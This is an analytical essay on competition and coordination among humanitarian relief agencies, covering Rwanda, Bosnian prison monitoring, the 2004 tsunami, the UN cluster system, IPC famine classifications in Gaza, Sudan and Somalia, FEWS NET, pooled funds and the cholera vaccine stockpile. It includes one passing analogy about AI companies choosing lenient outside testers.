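Some of the relief for Rwandans was well coordinated. Almost 200,000 refugees reached Tanzania's Ngara district at the end of April 1994, and ODI's team found UNHCR's leadership of the early response highly impressive. UNHCR had a clear mandate, skilled staff and the support of the Tanzanian government. It also controlled much of the money, because the European Union's relief office had decided to send all its funds for the refugees through UNHCR.

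Inside Rwanda, the UN's Department of Humanitarian Affairs was supposed to coordinate relief but did not control the agencies' funds. Its field office did little more than share information, and the evaluators described the relief system as having a "hollow core". The contrast with Ngara, in Tanzania, suggests that control of money matters but does not prove it, because Tanzania was at peace while Rwanda was in the middle of a civil war and genocide.

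UNHCR's control of funding was also less useful in Goma, where governments sent and paid for their own teams. It had asked them to supply eight separate packages of services, but several sent teams with similar skills. At one point UNHCR headquarters told the charity Oxfam that the American military was in charge of all water supply and that UNHCR would not cover Oxfam's large outlays. Work on water supply was duplicated, yet the tankers needed to carry water to a camp with no source of its own arrived late.

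The evaluators also found that donors spent freely once television showed refugees dying, but were reluctant, or agencies believed they were reluctant, to pay for preparations that might prove unnecessary. More locomotives and wagons for Tanzania's railways, for example, would have paid for themselves within weeks.

### Three prison monitors in Bosnia

The Geneva Conventions give the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) a special role in protecting prisoners of war. Its inspectors insist on seeing the whole prison and speaking to prisoners in private. They register each prisoner, track transfers and interview the prisoner again after release, so a commander who punishes someone for talking risks discovery.

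When war broke out in the former Yugoslavia in 1991, the ICRC was the only body that monitored prisons. During the Bosnian war, UN peacekeepers and a European Community mission began visiting them too. The peacekeepers had faced heavy criticism for failing to stop ethnic cleansing, and wanted to show journalists and donor governments that they could protect people. The European Community mission had come to observe ceasefires that had long since failed, and its staff hoped that prison visits would justify its existence and secure its funding. Neither body trained its staff to inspect prisons or registered the prisoners they met, and the inspectors did not usually insist on private interviews.

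Commanders preferred the newcomers because their visits were quick, raised few awkward questions and still looked good in public. When the ICRC asked for access, commanders often replied that the UN or the Europeans had already visited. Some said this even when nobody had visited, and the claim was plausible because international staff changed so often.

The extra monitors therefore did harm, because they made it easier for commanders to keep out the strict one. This could happen wherever the people under inspection decide who may enter. A frontier AI company that admits outside testers by invitation could choose the tester who asks for the least access, publicise the result and tell stricter testers that the work is done. A minimum standard for every inspection would remove the advantage of choosing a lenient inspector. The ICRC had such a standard for its own visits but could not impose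 it on the other monitors.

Cooley and Ron drew on about a hundred interviews, including some with Bosnian officers. They do not measure how many visits the ICRC lost or how many prisoners suffered as a result. The ICRC, one of the three rivals, published Ron's earlier study, on which the Bosnia case relies. Cooley and Ron concede in a footnote that Bosnia was less of a market than Goma, because nobody was bidding for contracts to visit prisons. The peacekeepers and the European mission wanted a role that would make them look useful to the governments funding them.

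### The tsunami: plenty of money

The Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004 killed more than 227,000 people in 14 countries. The Tsunami Evaluation Coalition, a group of relief and development agencies, jointly evaluated the response. In the coalition's overall summary, Telford and Cosgrave put international aid at $13.5 billion, against an estimated $9.9 billion in damage and losses (WFP 2006). The aid came to more than $7,100 per affected person, compared with about $3 per affected person for the 2004 floods in Bangladesh.

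The well-funded tsunami response suggests that a shortage of money is not the only reason agencies duplicate each other's work. *Initial Findings* (Cosgrave, 2005) concluded that local and international help had met people's immediate survival needs, but that agencies had generally not based relief on joint assessments of need. The Tsunami Evaluation Coalition's *Coordination of international humanitarian assistance in tsunami-affected countries* (2006) reports that more than 300 agencies were working in the Indonesian province of Aceh within a month, and that they held an average of 72 coordination meetings a week. Only 10 to 40 of the more than 250 international charities attended at any one time.

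Agencies assessed the same people several times and often did not publish the results. Foreign military forces set up too many field hospitals and tried to have patients transferred to them. Some charities withheld information so that they could be the only ones working with a particular community, and used the coordination meetings to announce their claim to it.

Agencies favoured visible projects, especially new houses and boats, over helping people earn a living again. Their focus on permanent houses also led them to neglect people in temporary shelter until the problem became a crisis. Six months after the tsunami, about 70,000 people in Aceh were still living in tents.

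The coalition's explanation is that charities normally coordinate partly because they are short of money. A small charity needs others to supply what it cannot, and cooperation can help it win government grants. After the tsunami, charities had more than enough money, so these reasons no longer applied. Competition for scarce funds can therefore encourage agencies to cooperate as well as discourage them, which the simple argument against competition leaves out.

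Agencies had plenty of money after the tsunami, but they still needed credit for their work. Much of the money came from the public, and charities wanted to show these donors results quickly. Many agencies reported pressure from the media and donors, although the evaluators thought it was more perceived than real. Donor governments, which were mostly allies, added to the crowd by favouring charities from their own countries. Visible work also helps raise money for the next disaster, so the tsunami case does not completely separate competition for visibility from competition for money. It does show that larger budgets alone will not stop duplication while each agency needs results under its own name.

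The same evaluation offers some support for the idea that bodies with a large share of the work take more care of what they have in common. The six or seven largest charities in Aceh, which accounted for perhaps 65 per cent of the charities' resources and projects, met regularly with each other. The evaluators blamed most of the poor coordination on the smaller charities. But large charities can also spare more staff for meetings. Coordination was easier in the Maldives, where there were few agencies and their offices were close together.

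The figures make the evidence look stronger than it is. The evaluators consulted more than 350 people, mostly nine to eleven months after the disaster, and had no agreed standard for good coordination. They said they relied on points that enough respondents agreed on, or on their own experience. The UN's coordination office, OCHA, managed the study and might gain from a finding that relief needed more coordination, although the evaluators also criticised OCHA.

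### One lead agency for each sector

In 2005, while agencies were still responding to the tsunami, a review for the UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator looked for ways to make relief more predictable. That December, the heads of the agencies in the Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), which brings together UN agencies, the Red Cross and groups of charities, agreed to organise relief in "clusters". A cluster consists of the organisations that work in one sector, such as health, and has a named lead. The lead gets members to assess needs together, identify gaps and agree on a plan. As the "provider of last resort", it also has to try to fill any critical gap that nobody else fills, as far as access, security and funding allow.

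The first nine clusters covered sectors in which relief often left gaps.

| Cluster | Lead |
|---|---|
| Camp management | UNHCR in conflicts; the International Organization for Migration in natural disasters |
| Emergency telecommunications | OCHA overall, with UNICEF and WFP responsible for parts |
| Early recovery | UN Development Programme |
| Emergency shelter | UNHCR in conflicts; the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies in natural disasters |
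| Health | WHO |
| Logistics | WFP |
| Nutrition | UNICEF |
| Protection | UNHCR in conflicts; UNICEF and the UN human rights office in natural disasters |
| Water and sanitation | UNICEF |

Under this system, one organisation would have been responsible for noticing that people in Aceh's temporary shelters were being left out. Members who share their plans can also see when two of them intend to work in the same village. But the lead organisation cannot order a charity to move, and it cannot take away the charity's money. Charities and the Red Cross do most of the work on the ground, while UN agencies lead most of the clusters. The ICRC stayed out of the system, though it observed many of the global working groups, according to OCHA (2007).

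The reform was close to the mildest of three options that ODI's team had set out after Rwanda, in which the agencies would keep their independence and make clearer agreements with each other. A stronger option was to send all UN relief money through the Department of Humanitarian Affairs, which would decide how much each agency received. The team preferred the third option, which was to merge the emergency work of the department, UNHCR, WFP and UNICEF into one body. It doubted that the mildest option would be enough to end the confusion and competition.

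The IASC replaced a planned evaluation of the clusters with a self-assessment because they had started work in the field late, partly for lack of guidance and funding (IASC, 2006). Funding for coordination, like funding for the shared register, came slowly.

Measuring whether clusters improve relief is also difficult. The tsunami evaluators joked that, by the number of meetings, Aceh would be the best-coordinated disaster response in history. *Cluster Approach Evaluation* (Stoddard, Harmer and colleagues, 2007) looked for measurable improvements two years into the reform. According to Groupe URD, a French research group, it concentrated on process indicators. These can show that a cluster has a lead and a plan, but not that fewer people go without clean water. *Cluster Approach Evaluation 2 Synthesis Report* (Steets, Grünewald and colleagues, 2010) therefore examined results in the field,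 in Chad, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti, Myanmar, the occupied Palestinian territory and Uganda. Relief workers had kept adapting the original design to local conditions, so clusters could work quite differently from one country to another.

### Leading a sector and competing in it

A cluster lead's role as coordinator can conflict with its own fundraising. Suppose the lead for water runs its own water projects and asks for money from the same donors as the charities in its cluster. It should tell donors if a charity can dig wells more cheaply, or if the worst shortage is in a district where the lead has no staff, but it may lose money by doing so. It also learns its rivals' plans at cluster meetings. If it helps to rank the sector's proposals for an appeal or a pooled fund, it has to judge its own bid against theirs, which even honest staff would find hard to do impartially.

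The reformers accepted this conflict in return for expertise. One aim OCHA lists is to place leadership with "the competent operational agency". An agency that runs water projects has expertise in water, and a provider of last resort needs its own engineers and trucks.

Complaints about this kind of conflict predate the clusters. UNHCR managed the airlift to Goma in 1994, and several agencies objected that it treated the flights as its own rather than a shared service. After the tsunami, WFP hosted the UN's joint logistics centre. Some OCHA staff thought WFP used the UN's shared aircraft mostly for its own benefit, while some WFP staff complained that they did not have exclusive use of "their" planes. The Tsunami Evaluation Coalition warned that naming sector leads would not remove the conflict, because some UN agencies were competing with charities for people to help and places to work.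 These accounts come partly from rivals, but they are consistent across two emergencies ten years apart.

A coordinator that runs no relief projects avoids the conflict, but the UN's experience with such coordinators has been disappointing. The Department of Humanitarian Affairs had no power over the agencies in Rwanda. In Sri Lanka after the tsunami, OCHA relied on short-term funding for its posts. It was late to send staff to the districts, and those it sent were junior. The UN's own country team doubted that OCHA was needed outside the capital. In Aceh, seven people held the post of senior UN coordinator between late February and early September 2005, some for only a week or two.

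Indonesia's government had more success with the reconstruction agency it created for Aceh in April 2005. The evaluators credited it with closer coordination and greater confidence among everyone involved. Unlike OCHA, the agency had the authority of the state. But only 128 of 438 registered charities had reported their activities to it by mid-September, partly because its form was confusing and some charities had already left.

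A neutral coordinator needs something that the other agencies want, such as money or permission to work. ODI's proposal to send UN relief funds through the Department of Humanitarian Affairs would have given control of the money to a coordinator with few projects of its own. ODI's team expected other UN agencies to dislike the idea, and under the cluster system each agency continued to raise its own funds.

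## Hunger warnings: from agencies' own assessments to a shared classification

The lead agency in a relief cluster sometimes has to judge its own bid for money against its rivals' bids. A similar conflict arises earlier, in estimating how many people need help. In the early 2000s, the agency making that estimate was usually seeking funding to provide the help.

### Who counted the hungry

In *According to need?*, Darcy and Hofmann (2003) of ODI examined how agencies and donors decided where people needed relief. The British, Australian and European Union aid offices paid for the study. The team interviewed more than 200 people and studied five cases: southern Africa, South Sudan together with Somalia, Afghanistan, Serbia, and a group of sudden natural disasters.

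Agencies that ran relief projects also did most of the assessments, often to support a request for funds. After a much-publicised disaster, donors accepted proposals for only a short time, so agencies wrote the proposal before the assessment or treated the two as one task. Agencies admitted that they described a crisis in terms of the problem they could solve. A medical agency stressed disease, for example, and a children's agency stressed children who had lost their families. Charities usually paid for assessments themselves and recovered the cost only if a donor funded the project, which may have discouraged them from looking for need where funding was unlikely.

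In Afghanistan, the number of people agencies described as affected by the food crisis rose from 3.5 million to 9 million between September and November 2001. American bombing had made the crisis worse, but Darcy and Hofmann did not believe it was close to three times as bad. The head of USAID later announced that a famine had been averted, although it was unclear whether there had been a threat of famine or whether food aid had prevented one. A high estimate could help agencies and donors raise money and later claim success. The estimate also rose just as Western governments became interested in Afghanistan, so donors' politics and agencies' fundraising both favored a higher number.

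Self-interest could lead agencies to understate need as well as exaggerate it, depending on the funding they expected. In South Sudan and Somalia, agencies had come to regard acute malnutrition in 20 per cent of children as normal, twice the level that international standards accept. Some told the researchers that applying the standards would commit them to feeding programmes that they could never close and that donors would not fund.

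An agency that kept exaggerating would in principle lose its donors' trust, but few people checked old assessments against what had happened, and some donors had begun to build assessment teams of their own. Darcy and Hofmann still doubted that a separate UN assessor would work, because they expected the agencies to sideline it. Hired consultants would also want their clients to hire them again. They recommended instead that specialists from several agencies agree on priorities, with help from independent experts, and that the food sector adopt one scale linking levels of hunger to death rates and other indicators. WFP, which had a large stake in the findings, later commissioned *A review of the links between needs assessment and decision-making* (Darcy, Anderson and Majid, 2007).

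### A common scale

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) closely resembles the scale that Darcy and Hofmann wanted. Analysts in a Somalia unit of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) introduced it in 2004. Fifteen organisations now run it together, including FAO, WFP, UNICEF, Oxfam, Save the Children and the American-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET).

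The IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021) sets out the procedure. A working group in each country, hosted by the government where feasible, brings together officials, UN agencies, charities and academics. Its analysts use existing surveys rather than collecting their own data. They grade each survey for reliability and debate what the evidence shows until they agree. An analysis usually takes one to three months, not counting planning.

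The analysts sort households into five phases: Minimal, Stressed, Crisis, Emergency and Catastrophe. They then give the area the worst phase that at least 20 per cent of its households have reached or passed. If 10 per cent of households in a district are in Catastrophe, 15 per cent in Emergency and 30 per cent in Crisis, the district is in Emergency, because 25 per cent of households have reached that phase but only 10 per cent have reached Catastrophe.

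Phase 5 has an extra rule. An area is in Famine only if it passes three thresholds:

- At least 20 per cent of households face an extreme lack of food.
- At least 30 per cent of young children are acutely malnourished, judged by their weight for their height.
- At least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from the combination of hunger and disease.

In a district of 500,000 people, the last threshold means 100 deaths a day, not counting deaths from violence. Households can therefore be in Catastrophe in an area that is not in Famine.

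Famine findings are also graded by the strength of the evidence. According to FEWS NET, a finding rests on "solid evidence" if the data clearly pass all three thresholds, and on "reasonable evidence" if they clearly pass two and other information suggests that the area has probably passed the third. The 2021 manual called the weaker grade "Famine Likely". Before the IPC can publish either finding, a Famine Review Committee of four to six outside experts must examine it, and the committee's report is public.

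These rules make it harder for one agency to inflate its own appeal, because it has to show its evidence to other organisations and persuade them, and some of them want the same donors' money. The manual also rules out using the IPC to measure the effects of aid, so an agency cannot properly use the scale to claim that its food prevented a famine. But the participating agencies could all gain from a higher total, and most of the data still come from organisations that deliver relief. The committee is the main protection against exaggeration that would benefit all the agencies.

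The committee is more independent of fundraising than it is of the IPC. Two of its four established members in 2025 had worked on the IPC's manuals: Nicholas Haan led the work on the first, and Andrew Seal helped to write the current one. Two IPC staff members co-chair the committee. Reviewers with these ties can judge whether a team followed the method, but they may be less likely to question the method itself.

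A study in *Nature Food* (2025) suggests that IPC analysts tend to underestimate hunger. Erin Lentz, Kathy Baylis, Hope Michelson and Chungmann Kim re-examined nearly 10,000 area analyses and found that suspiciously many areas fell just short of the 20 per cent line for Crisis. They estimated that about 293 million people were in Crisis or worse, compared with the 227 million that the IPC teams had counted. The teams may have feared accusations of exaggeration, or may have settled on the lower figure when their indicators disagreed. Darcy and Hofmann had warned that joint assessments could create a "false consensus".

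### Gaza, August 2025

The IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) published its fifth review of Gaza on 22 August, after checking an analysis of four areas by a team from several agencies. The table gives the results for 1 July to 15 August.

| Area | Households in Catastrophe | Acute malnutrition | Committee's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Gaza | 40% | Too little evidence | No classification |
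| Gaza Governorate | 30% | Phase 5, extremely critical | Famine, with reasonable evidence |
| Deir al-Balah | 25% | Phase 3, serious | Emergency |
| Khan Younis | 20% | Phase 3, serious | Emergency |

Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City, passed the food threshold because 30 per cent of its households were in Catastrophe. It also passed the malnutrition threshold, which is 15 per cent when health workers measure children's upper arms, as they had there, instead of their weight and height. An IPC alert in late July had put the rate in Gaza City at 16.5 per cent. The team could not reach a conclusion about deaths, so the committee examined that evidence itself. It concluded that the area was in Famine, at the weaker grade of evidence.

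Deir al-Balah and Khan Younis also crossed the food threshold, but malnutrition there was two phases lower. The committee agreed with the team that both areas were in Emergency and would probably enter Famine by the end of September.

North Gaza had the largest share of households in Catastrophe, and the committee judged conditions there to be as bad as in Gaza Governorate or worse, but it declined to classify the area because it had too little information about the people living there. This decision counts against the suspicion that the committee looks for famines to announce. It also means that an area can go without a famine finding because assessors cannot get in.

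Israel's foreign ministry denied that there was a famine. It accused the IPC of lowering the malnutrition threshold from 30 to 15 per cent for this one report, and of ignoring its own test on deaths. The first charge is wrong, because the 2021 manual already included the 15 per cent threshold for arm measurements alongside the 30 per cent threshold for weight and height. The second is stronger, because the evidence on deaths was incomplete, though the committee acknowledged this and lowered the grade of its finding. Israel also controlled entry to Gaza, so it had some influence over how complete the evidence could be.

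As well as classifying the situation, the committee's report called for a ceasefire and declared that "the time for debate and hesitation has passed". Its findings may justify such language, but using it makes it easier for a government to portray the measurement as advocacy. In December 2025, after a ceasefire had let in more food, the IPC lowered its classification, finding that no part of Gaza was still in Famine.

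### Sudan and the government's seat at the table

Sudan's government had more formal influence over the IPC than Israel did, because Sudan's government took part in the national working group. On 1 August 2024 the review committee found famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people near El Fasher in Darfur, a finding the government disputed. On 23 December, the day before the next IPC report, the agriculture minister withdrew the government from the system. In a letter reported by Reuters, the minister accused the IPC of issuing unreliable reports that undermined Sudan's "sovereignty and dignity".

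The IPC published the next day anyway, as its rules allow, and reported famine in five areas. When a working group cannot agree about a possible famine, any partner organisation or the IPC's support unit can ask for a review. A partner can also make its own classification on the same scale, with a notice that it does not represent a consensus. A government that leaves the working group therefore loses its say in the classification but cannot block it.

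Governments and armed groups can still block data collection. The manual allows weaker evidence from places surveyors cannot reach, including measurements of people who have just fled, but this makes findings easier to dispute. In November 2025 the committee found famine in El Fasher and Kadugli, two cities where fighting had kept out most outsiders. The obstruction in Sudan and Gaza came from warring parties, and changing how donors fund relief agencies would do little to remove it.

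### Somalia: warnings without money

Somalia, where the IPC began, shows that good warnings may not bring money in time. Forecasters warned in August 2010 that the coming rains would probably fail. By March 2011, FEWS NET and FAO's Somalia unit were warning that another poor season could bring famine. The UN declared famine in two southern areas on 20 July, and large sums arrived only after that. Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson later estimated that about 258,000 people died between October 2010 and April 2012. UN officials have often said that about half of them had died before the declaration.

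Donors held back partly because the armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the south and had driven out WFP and other agencies. American anti-terrorism law also made donors and charities afraid that aid would reach the group. Even so, the classification had done what its designers intended, and governments did not act on it. Most of the people Darcy and Hofmann interviewed had expected as much. They thought relief was limited more by a lack of will to act than by a lack of evidence.

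The famine thresholds add to the delay if donors treat them as the signal to pay. An area meets the third threshold only when people are already dying in large numbers, and according to the manual, any response to a famine finding comes late. The IPC tries to prompt earlier action by describing Emergency as a phase in which people need urgent help to survive, and by projecting famines months ahead. But the strict definition that makes the word "famine" credible also tempts donors to wait for it. The IPC has rarely used the word, though Al Jazeera's *What has led to a famine being confirmed in Gaza?* lists earlier classifications in Somalia, South Sudan and Sudan.

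### FEWS NET, a second opinion with one funder

The United States set up FEWS NET in 1985, after the famine in Ethiopia, and was its only funder. FEWS NET helps to run the IPC but also publishes its own analyses on the same scale. The United States was the world's largest donor of food aid and had to pay more when hunger rose. An assessor with such a funder might be tempted to understate need, whereas a relief agency might be tempted to overstate it. Agreement between the two is therefore stronger evidence than agreement between two relief agencies.

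FEWS NET and the review committee did not always agree. In spring 2024 FEWS NET concluded that northern Gaza was probably already in famine. That June the committee did not find the analysis plausible, partly because it left out commercial and privately contracted food deliveries. This overlap was useful in the sense described earlier, because separate analysts reached different answers and someone compared them. The donor-funded analysts were the more alarmed, so the donor's interest in a low figure had not obviously influenced them.

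In a second dispute, in December 2024, FEWS NET withdrew a famine warning for North Gaza after the American ambassador to Israel publicly attacked it for using outdated population figures. The Associated Press reported that USAID, which paid for FEWS NET, had asked for the withdrawal. The number of people left in North Gaza was uncertain, so there was a real reason to revise the analysis. But when an assessor's only funder makes such a request, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the assessor is correcting its work or following an instruction.

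In late January 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign aid and ordered contractors to stop work. FEWS NET suspended its analysis and its website went offline, cutting off access to years of past reports as well as new warnings. It closed because one government had stopped paying for almost all work of this kind, not because anyone had found its forecasts faulty overall. It resumed part of its work later that year.

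The IPC kept going because several donors fund it and its partners lend it analysts. But during the months when FEWS NET was shut down, the IPC lacked the partner best equipped to classify a country without its government's agreement, and Sudan's government was boycotting the IPC at the time. A second funder would have made FEWS NET harder to shut down without making it less independent of the relief agencies whose figures it could check.

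## Pooled funds, the shared vaccine stockpile and mergers

The IPC kept working through the American aid freeze because several donors paid for it. Pooled funds give relief agencies similar protection, and agencies don't have to appeal to each of the fund's donors separately. Agencies have also tried to end their rivalry by putting a joint committee in charge of a scarce supply. The UN has experimented with joint offices and is now considering mergers.

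### The UN's emergency fund

The Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) has made grants since 2006 from a single pool of money that donors cannot earmark. When a flood or an outbreak strikes, the UN agencies in the country agree on the most urgent projects, and the UN's senior official there sends a joint request to headquarters. The Emergency Relief Coordinator, who heads OCHA, decides whether to approve it. CERF reserves a third of its grant money for older crises that donors neglect. For these, headquarters picks the countries, and the agencies in each country divide a fixed sum.

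According to the United Nations' *Central Emergency Response Fund* (2011), the Coordinator approved $342 million for 43 countries and territories in the year to June 2011. Approval took an average of 2.4 working days from the final proposal in new emergencies and 4.4 in neglected ones.

The same report summarises an independent evaluation of CERF's first five years by Channel Research, a Belgian consultancy. The consultants considered CERF one of the quickest sources of relief money. After the Haiti earthquake of 2010, the Coordinator announced a grant within 24 hours and paid it out in less than a week. But charities do much of the work on the ground, and CERF pays only UN agencies directly, apart from an experiment during the COVID-19 pandemic (CERF, 2026). CERF had shortened the wait for donors, but the consultants estimated that agencies took another two and a half to three months to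 pass money on to charities.

CERF also paid for things that no single agency could claim as its own, such as shared aircraft and emergency communications. In 2010 it gave FAO $4.7 million to fight locusts in Madagascar before they destroyed the crops. The UN estimates that the losses would otherwise have been at least 28 times the cost, though this can't be observed directly.

CERF's money could also increase competition between agencies, especially when those in one country were dividing the money for a neglected crisis. The Secretary-General's report describes this mildly, but GSDRC's *5-year evaluation of the central emergency response fund* (2011), a British research service's digest of the same evaluation, reports that where UN agencies ran the process with little openness, the money led to "increased distrust and acrimony". This was probably because the sum was fixed. A good appeal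 to donors may attract new money, but an agency can get more of a fixed sum only if another agency gets less.

The agencies' bids were hard to check because CERF relied on the agencies to assess needs and report on their own projects. The UN's coordinators recommended projects but had no authority to oversee them. The consultants found that agencies chose priorities better when they had assessed needs jointly, which fits the experience with the shared hunger scale.

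Pooling had not spread the financial risk very far either, because seven donors supplied more than 80 per cent of the money. It also does not replace direct giving. The Stockholm Environment Institute's *Pooled funds catalyse funding* (2026) finds that governments often give a country more relief money after CERF has supported it. CERF may draw donors' attention to a crisis, but a worsening crisis would tend to attract both kinds of money anyway.

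### Country funds and their referees

The country-based funds make decisions closer to the crisis, and charities can apply to them directly. The UN's humanitarian coordinator in each country chairs a board of donors, UN agencies and charities, and approves the projects. *Evaluation of the Common Humanitarian Fund* (Goyder, 2011) covers the first three funds, in Sudan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic.

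In these countries the clusters, sector groups mostly led by UN agencies, ranked the projects. The lead agencies wanted the money too, so they had to act as "both referees and players". Charities felt that the lead agencies and a few large international charities got more than their share. There was also strong pressure to split the money about equally among the strongest clusters, regardless of need. Evaluators visiting the Central African Republic found that some health centres the fund had helped to build had no water supply, because each cluster handled its own sector. Competition worsened as donors' contributions to the three funds fell from about $295 million in 2008 to just over $200 million in 2010.

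Agencies could also press the coordinator, who controlled a reserve for sudden emergencies. In Congo the reserve was the most effective and least disputed part of the fund. In Sudan many clusters believed that the coordinator also used the reserve for projects that had not won funding through the normal process, and Goyder saw this as a sign of the pressure UN agencies could apply. About a quarter of the Sudan fund's money in 2010 went out through the reserve or other special grants. The evidence on motives is weak, since agencies' opinions of the funds depended heavily on whether they had received money.

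Some of the remedies were simple. Staff in Congo compared funding gaps across provinces and sectors before setting the amount for each. In South Kivu, one cluster removed applicants' names and asked members who were not applying to judge the proposals. UNICEF stopped submitting projects through the four clusters it led in Congo, although this was easier for UNICEF than for others because those clusters had a large separate source of money.

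OCHA (2019) published the first conclusions of a wider evaluation of the pooled funds, covering 2015 to 2018 and based partly on interviews with 550 people. The evaluators found that the funds had become quicker, and that many people considered them faster than other donors. Coordinators had used them to fill gaps, and said that controlling money strengthened their leadership. But some coordinators had made decisions that donors or advisory boards opposed or found opaque, and one weak official could damage a whole fund. The evaluators had only anecdotal and second-hand evidence that the grants saved lives, because relief agencies collect little data on results. OCHA manages the funds and ordered the evaluation, so it had an interest in a favourable report.

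The UN's internal auditors later found that coordinators were still giving up openness for speed. OIOS's *Audit of the management and oversight of country-based pooled funds* (2025) found that coordinators awarded 58 per cent of the money in 2023 and 56 per cent in 2024 through reserve grants, for which only invited organisations could apply. The auditors examined 15 rounds of these grants. In ten, officials had chosen a single organisation for each project, and in five of those ten nobody had recorded why.

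UN agencies may now have less to gain from lobbying these funds. In 2023 and 2024 they kept about 14 per cent of the money, not counting what they passed on to charities. In 2009 the funds allocated 64 per cent of their money to UN agencies in Sudan and 55 per cent in Congo, but only 19 per cent in the Central African Republic. Because the share varied so much by country, part of the change since 2009 may come from which countries had funds.

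The country funds are also too small to end the competition elsewhere. OCHA wants each fund to raise 15 per cent of what donors gave to its country's relief plan the year before. Only the fund for the Palestinian territories met this target in 2023, and only Sudan's did in 2024. Agencies still raise most of their money directly from donors, so competition for financing could still pull relief money away from what the evidence supports, as the UN's Joint Inspection Unit warned (JIU, 2012).

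### American money on American terms

In March 2025, as aid budgets fell, OCHA began a "humanitarian reset" to decide what relief agencies could do with less money. OCHA's head, Tom Fletcher, wanted more of the remaining money to go through pooled funds. According to Tuoi Tre News, American humanitarian contributions to the UN fell from $14.1 billion in 2024 to $3.38 billion in 2025.

On 29 December 2025 the United States promised $2 billion to the UN's pooled funds, more than all donors had paid into the country funds in 2024. Keaten and Lee (2025) reported that the Trump administration was also warning UN agencies to "adapt, shrink or die". The United Nations' *Noon briefing of 29 December 2025* (2025) lists 17 countries and the Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) as the recipients. The United States chose the countries and left out Afghanistan and Yemen, which the UN considered priorities.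 Murphy (2026), in *Further Details on US 2 billion contribution to UN Programs*, quoted a confidential US-UN memorandum that called for less spending on overheads and "non-core activities". Konyndyk, the former USAID official, told Devex that the money was "better than zero" and that he generally liked pooled funds.

According to UN News, the American money had tripled the pooled funding available in the chosen crises by May 2026, and six of those crises had started the year with none. That month the United States added another $1.8 billion. Agencies and charities in each chosen country could apply to a large common fund, as the designers of pooled funds intended. But the United States made the most important decision, which was which countries would have such a fund. A donor that can choose which fund to fill has much of the control it would get from earmarking.

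A government made a political choice to exclude Afghanistan and Yemen, and changing how agencies compete would not have prevented it. CERF could make up for some of the exclusion. Xinhua's *UN allocates 160 mln USD for humanitarian aid in 12 humanitarian countries* (2026) reports that CERF released $150 million in October 2026 for 12 neglected crises, including those in both countries. That averages $12.5 million per crisis, while the first American payment averaged over $100 million per listed country, even if a few hundred million of it went to CERF.

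The United States also kept giving to agencies directly. RTTNews' *US Pledges $1 Bln In Aid To UNICEF, WFP* (2026) reports that the United States announced more than $1 billion in awards to the two agencies in June 2026, and WFP said its share was $800 million. Large agencies therefore still have good reason to seek money from the biggest donor on their own.

### One committee for emergency vaccines

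WHO, UNICEF, MSF and the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies all respond to epidemics and could easily have bid against each other for vaccine. Instead, they decide together who gets the emergency supply through the International Coordinating Group on Vaccine Provision, which was set up in 1997 after major meningitis outbreaks in Africa.

UNICEF's *Global emergency vaccine stockpiles* explains that emergency vaccines need special arrangements because demand comes in sudden peaks, manufacturers earn little from them, and expanding production can take years. A stockpile is also a common good, like the unbuilt register in the earlier example.

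A government facing an outbreak applies to the group's secretariat at WHO. It sends evidence of the outbreak, a vaccination plan and details of the vaccine it already has, and must show it can store and deliver the doses. The secretariat passes the request to the four members, which aim to decide within two working days of receiving complete information. UNICEF then buys the doses and arranges delivery. Gavi pays for the vaccine and its distribution in countries that qualify for its support. Because governments are the applicants, the four members do not judge their own bids, unlike the cluster leads in Sudan and Congo.

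Cholera put the system under severe strain. In 2022, with outbreaks in 29 countries, the group told countries to give one dose instead of two, according to Irving's *Cholera Outbreak Strikes 29 Countries, Highlights Vaccine Shortage*. A single dose gives shorter protection and works less well in young children, but it lets the same supply reach twice as many people, which matters more in the middle of an outbreak. From October 2022 the group approved emergency campaigns in 27 countries that reached almost 139 million people, according to Manchester Times' *Preventative cholera vaccination resumes as global supply swells*.

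Requests still exceeded the stock, and doses left the stockpile about as fast as manufacturers could supply them. A Gavi spokesperson told Health Policy Watch that the group approved 14 million doses in one two-month period, twice what the stockpile then held. It approved another 13.9 million in the first three months of 2025, according to Gavi's *What is the cholera vaccine stockpile?*.

The group kept scarce vaccine for outbreaks. The main drawback was that for several years countries could not run preventive campaigns, which might have stopped some outbreaks from starting. These campaigns resumed in 2026, after annual production rose from 35 million doses in 2022 to nearly 70 million in 2025, according to UNICEF's *Preventive cholera vaccination resumes as global supply reaches critical milestone*. The increase came from manufacturers and Gavi's money, and the group, whose role is to share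 out doses, could not have produced it. On 22 June 2026 the emergency stockpile held 5 million doses.

Reported cholera cases fell in 2025, but deaths rose to nearly 7,600. Deaths also depend on clean water and quick treatment, so they are a poor measure of how well the committee shared out vaccine. Four organisations with different donors and cultures did manage to agree on rationing throughout a long shortage. It is unclear how they would have behaved without the committee, though the competition for water contracts and field hospitals in other emergencies gives some idea.

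### Joint offices and mergers

The UN tried a milder form of merger in 2007, when eight countries, including Mozambique, Pakistan, Rwanda and Viet Nam, volunteered for a scheme called "Delivering as One". The UN agencies in each country were to have one leader, one programme, one budget and, where possible, one office. Several of the countries also set up pooled funds for their joint programmes.

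An independent evaluation for the General Assembly in 2012 credited the pilots with more joint planning and a stronger role for the host governments. It found much less progress on shared offices and services. Staff still answered mainly to their own headquarters, each with its own board, rules and fundraising. A country director who gave up a project for the joint programme was helping colleagues who had no say over the director's career. The evaluation concluded that further reform would require bolder measures, such as reducing the number of UN organisations and changing their mandates and funding.

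The UN80 reform, which the Secretary-General launched in 2025 as the UN's income fell, has taken up such measures. IISD counts 31 work packages and 86 actions in three streams: cutting costs, reviewing mandates and changing structures. A leaked paper, the UN80 Task Force's *UN80 structural changes and programmatic realignment*, collects unattributed suggestions for mergers. One would combine OCHA, UNHCR and the International Organization for Migration (IOM), much like the merger ODI's team preferred after Rwanda. Others would merge UN Women with the UN Population Fund (UNFPA), or put various units working on AI, cyber issues and data under one senior official. The paper also suggests sending at least a quarter of funding through centrally managed pooled funds, so that agencies collaborate more and compete less.

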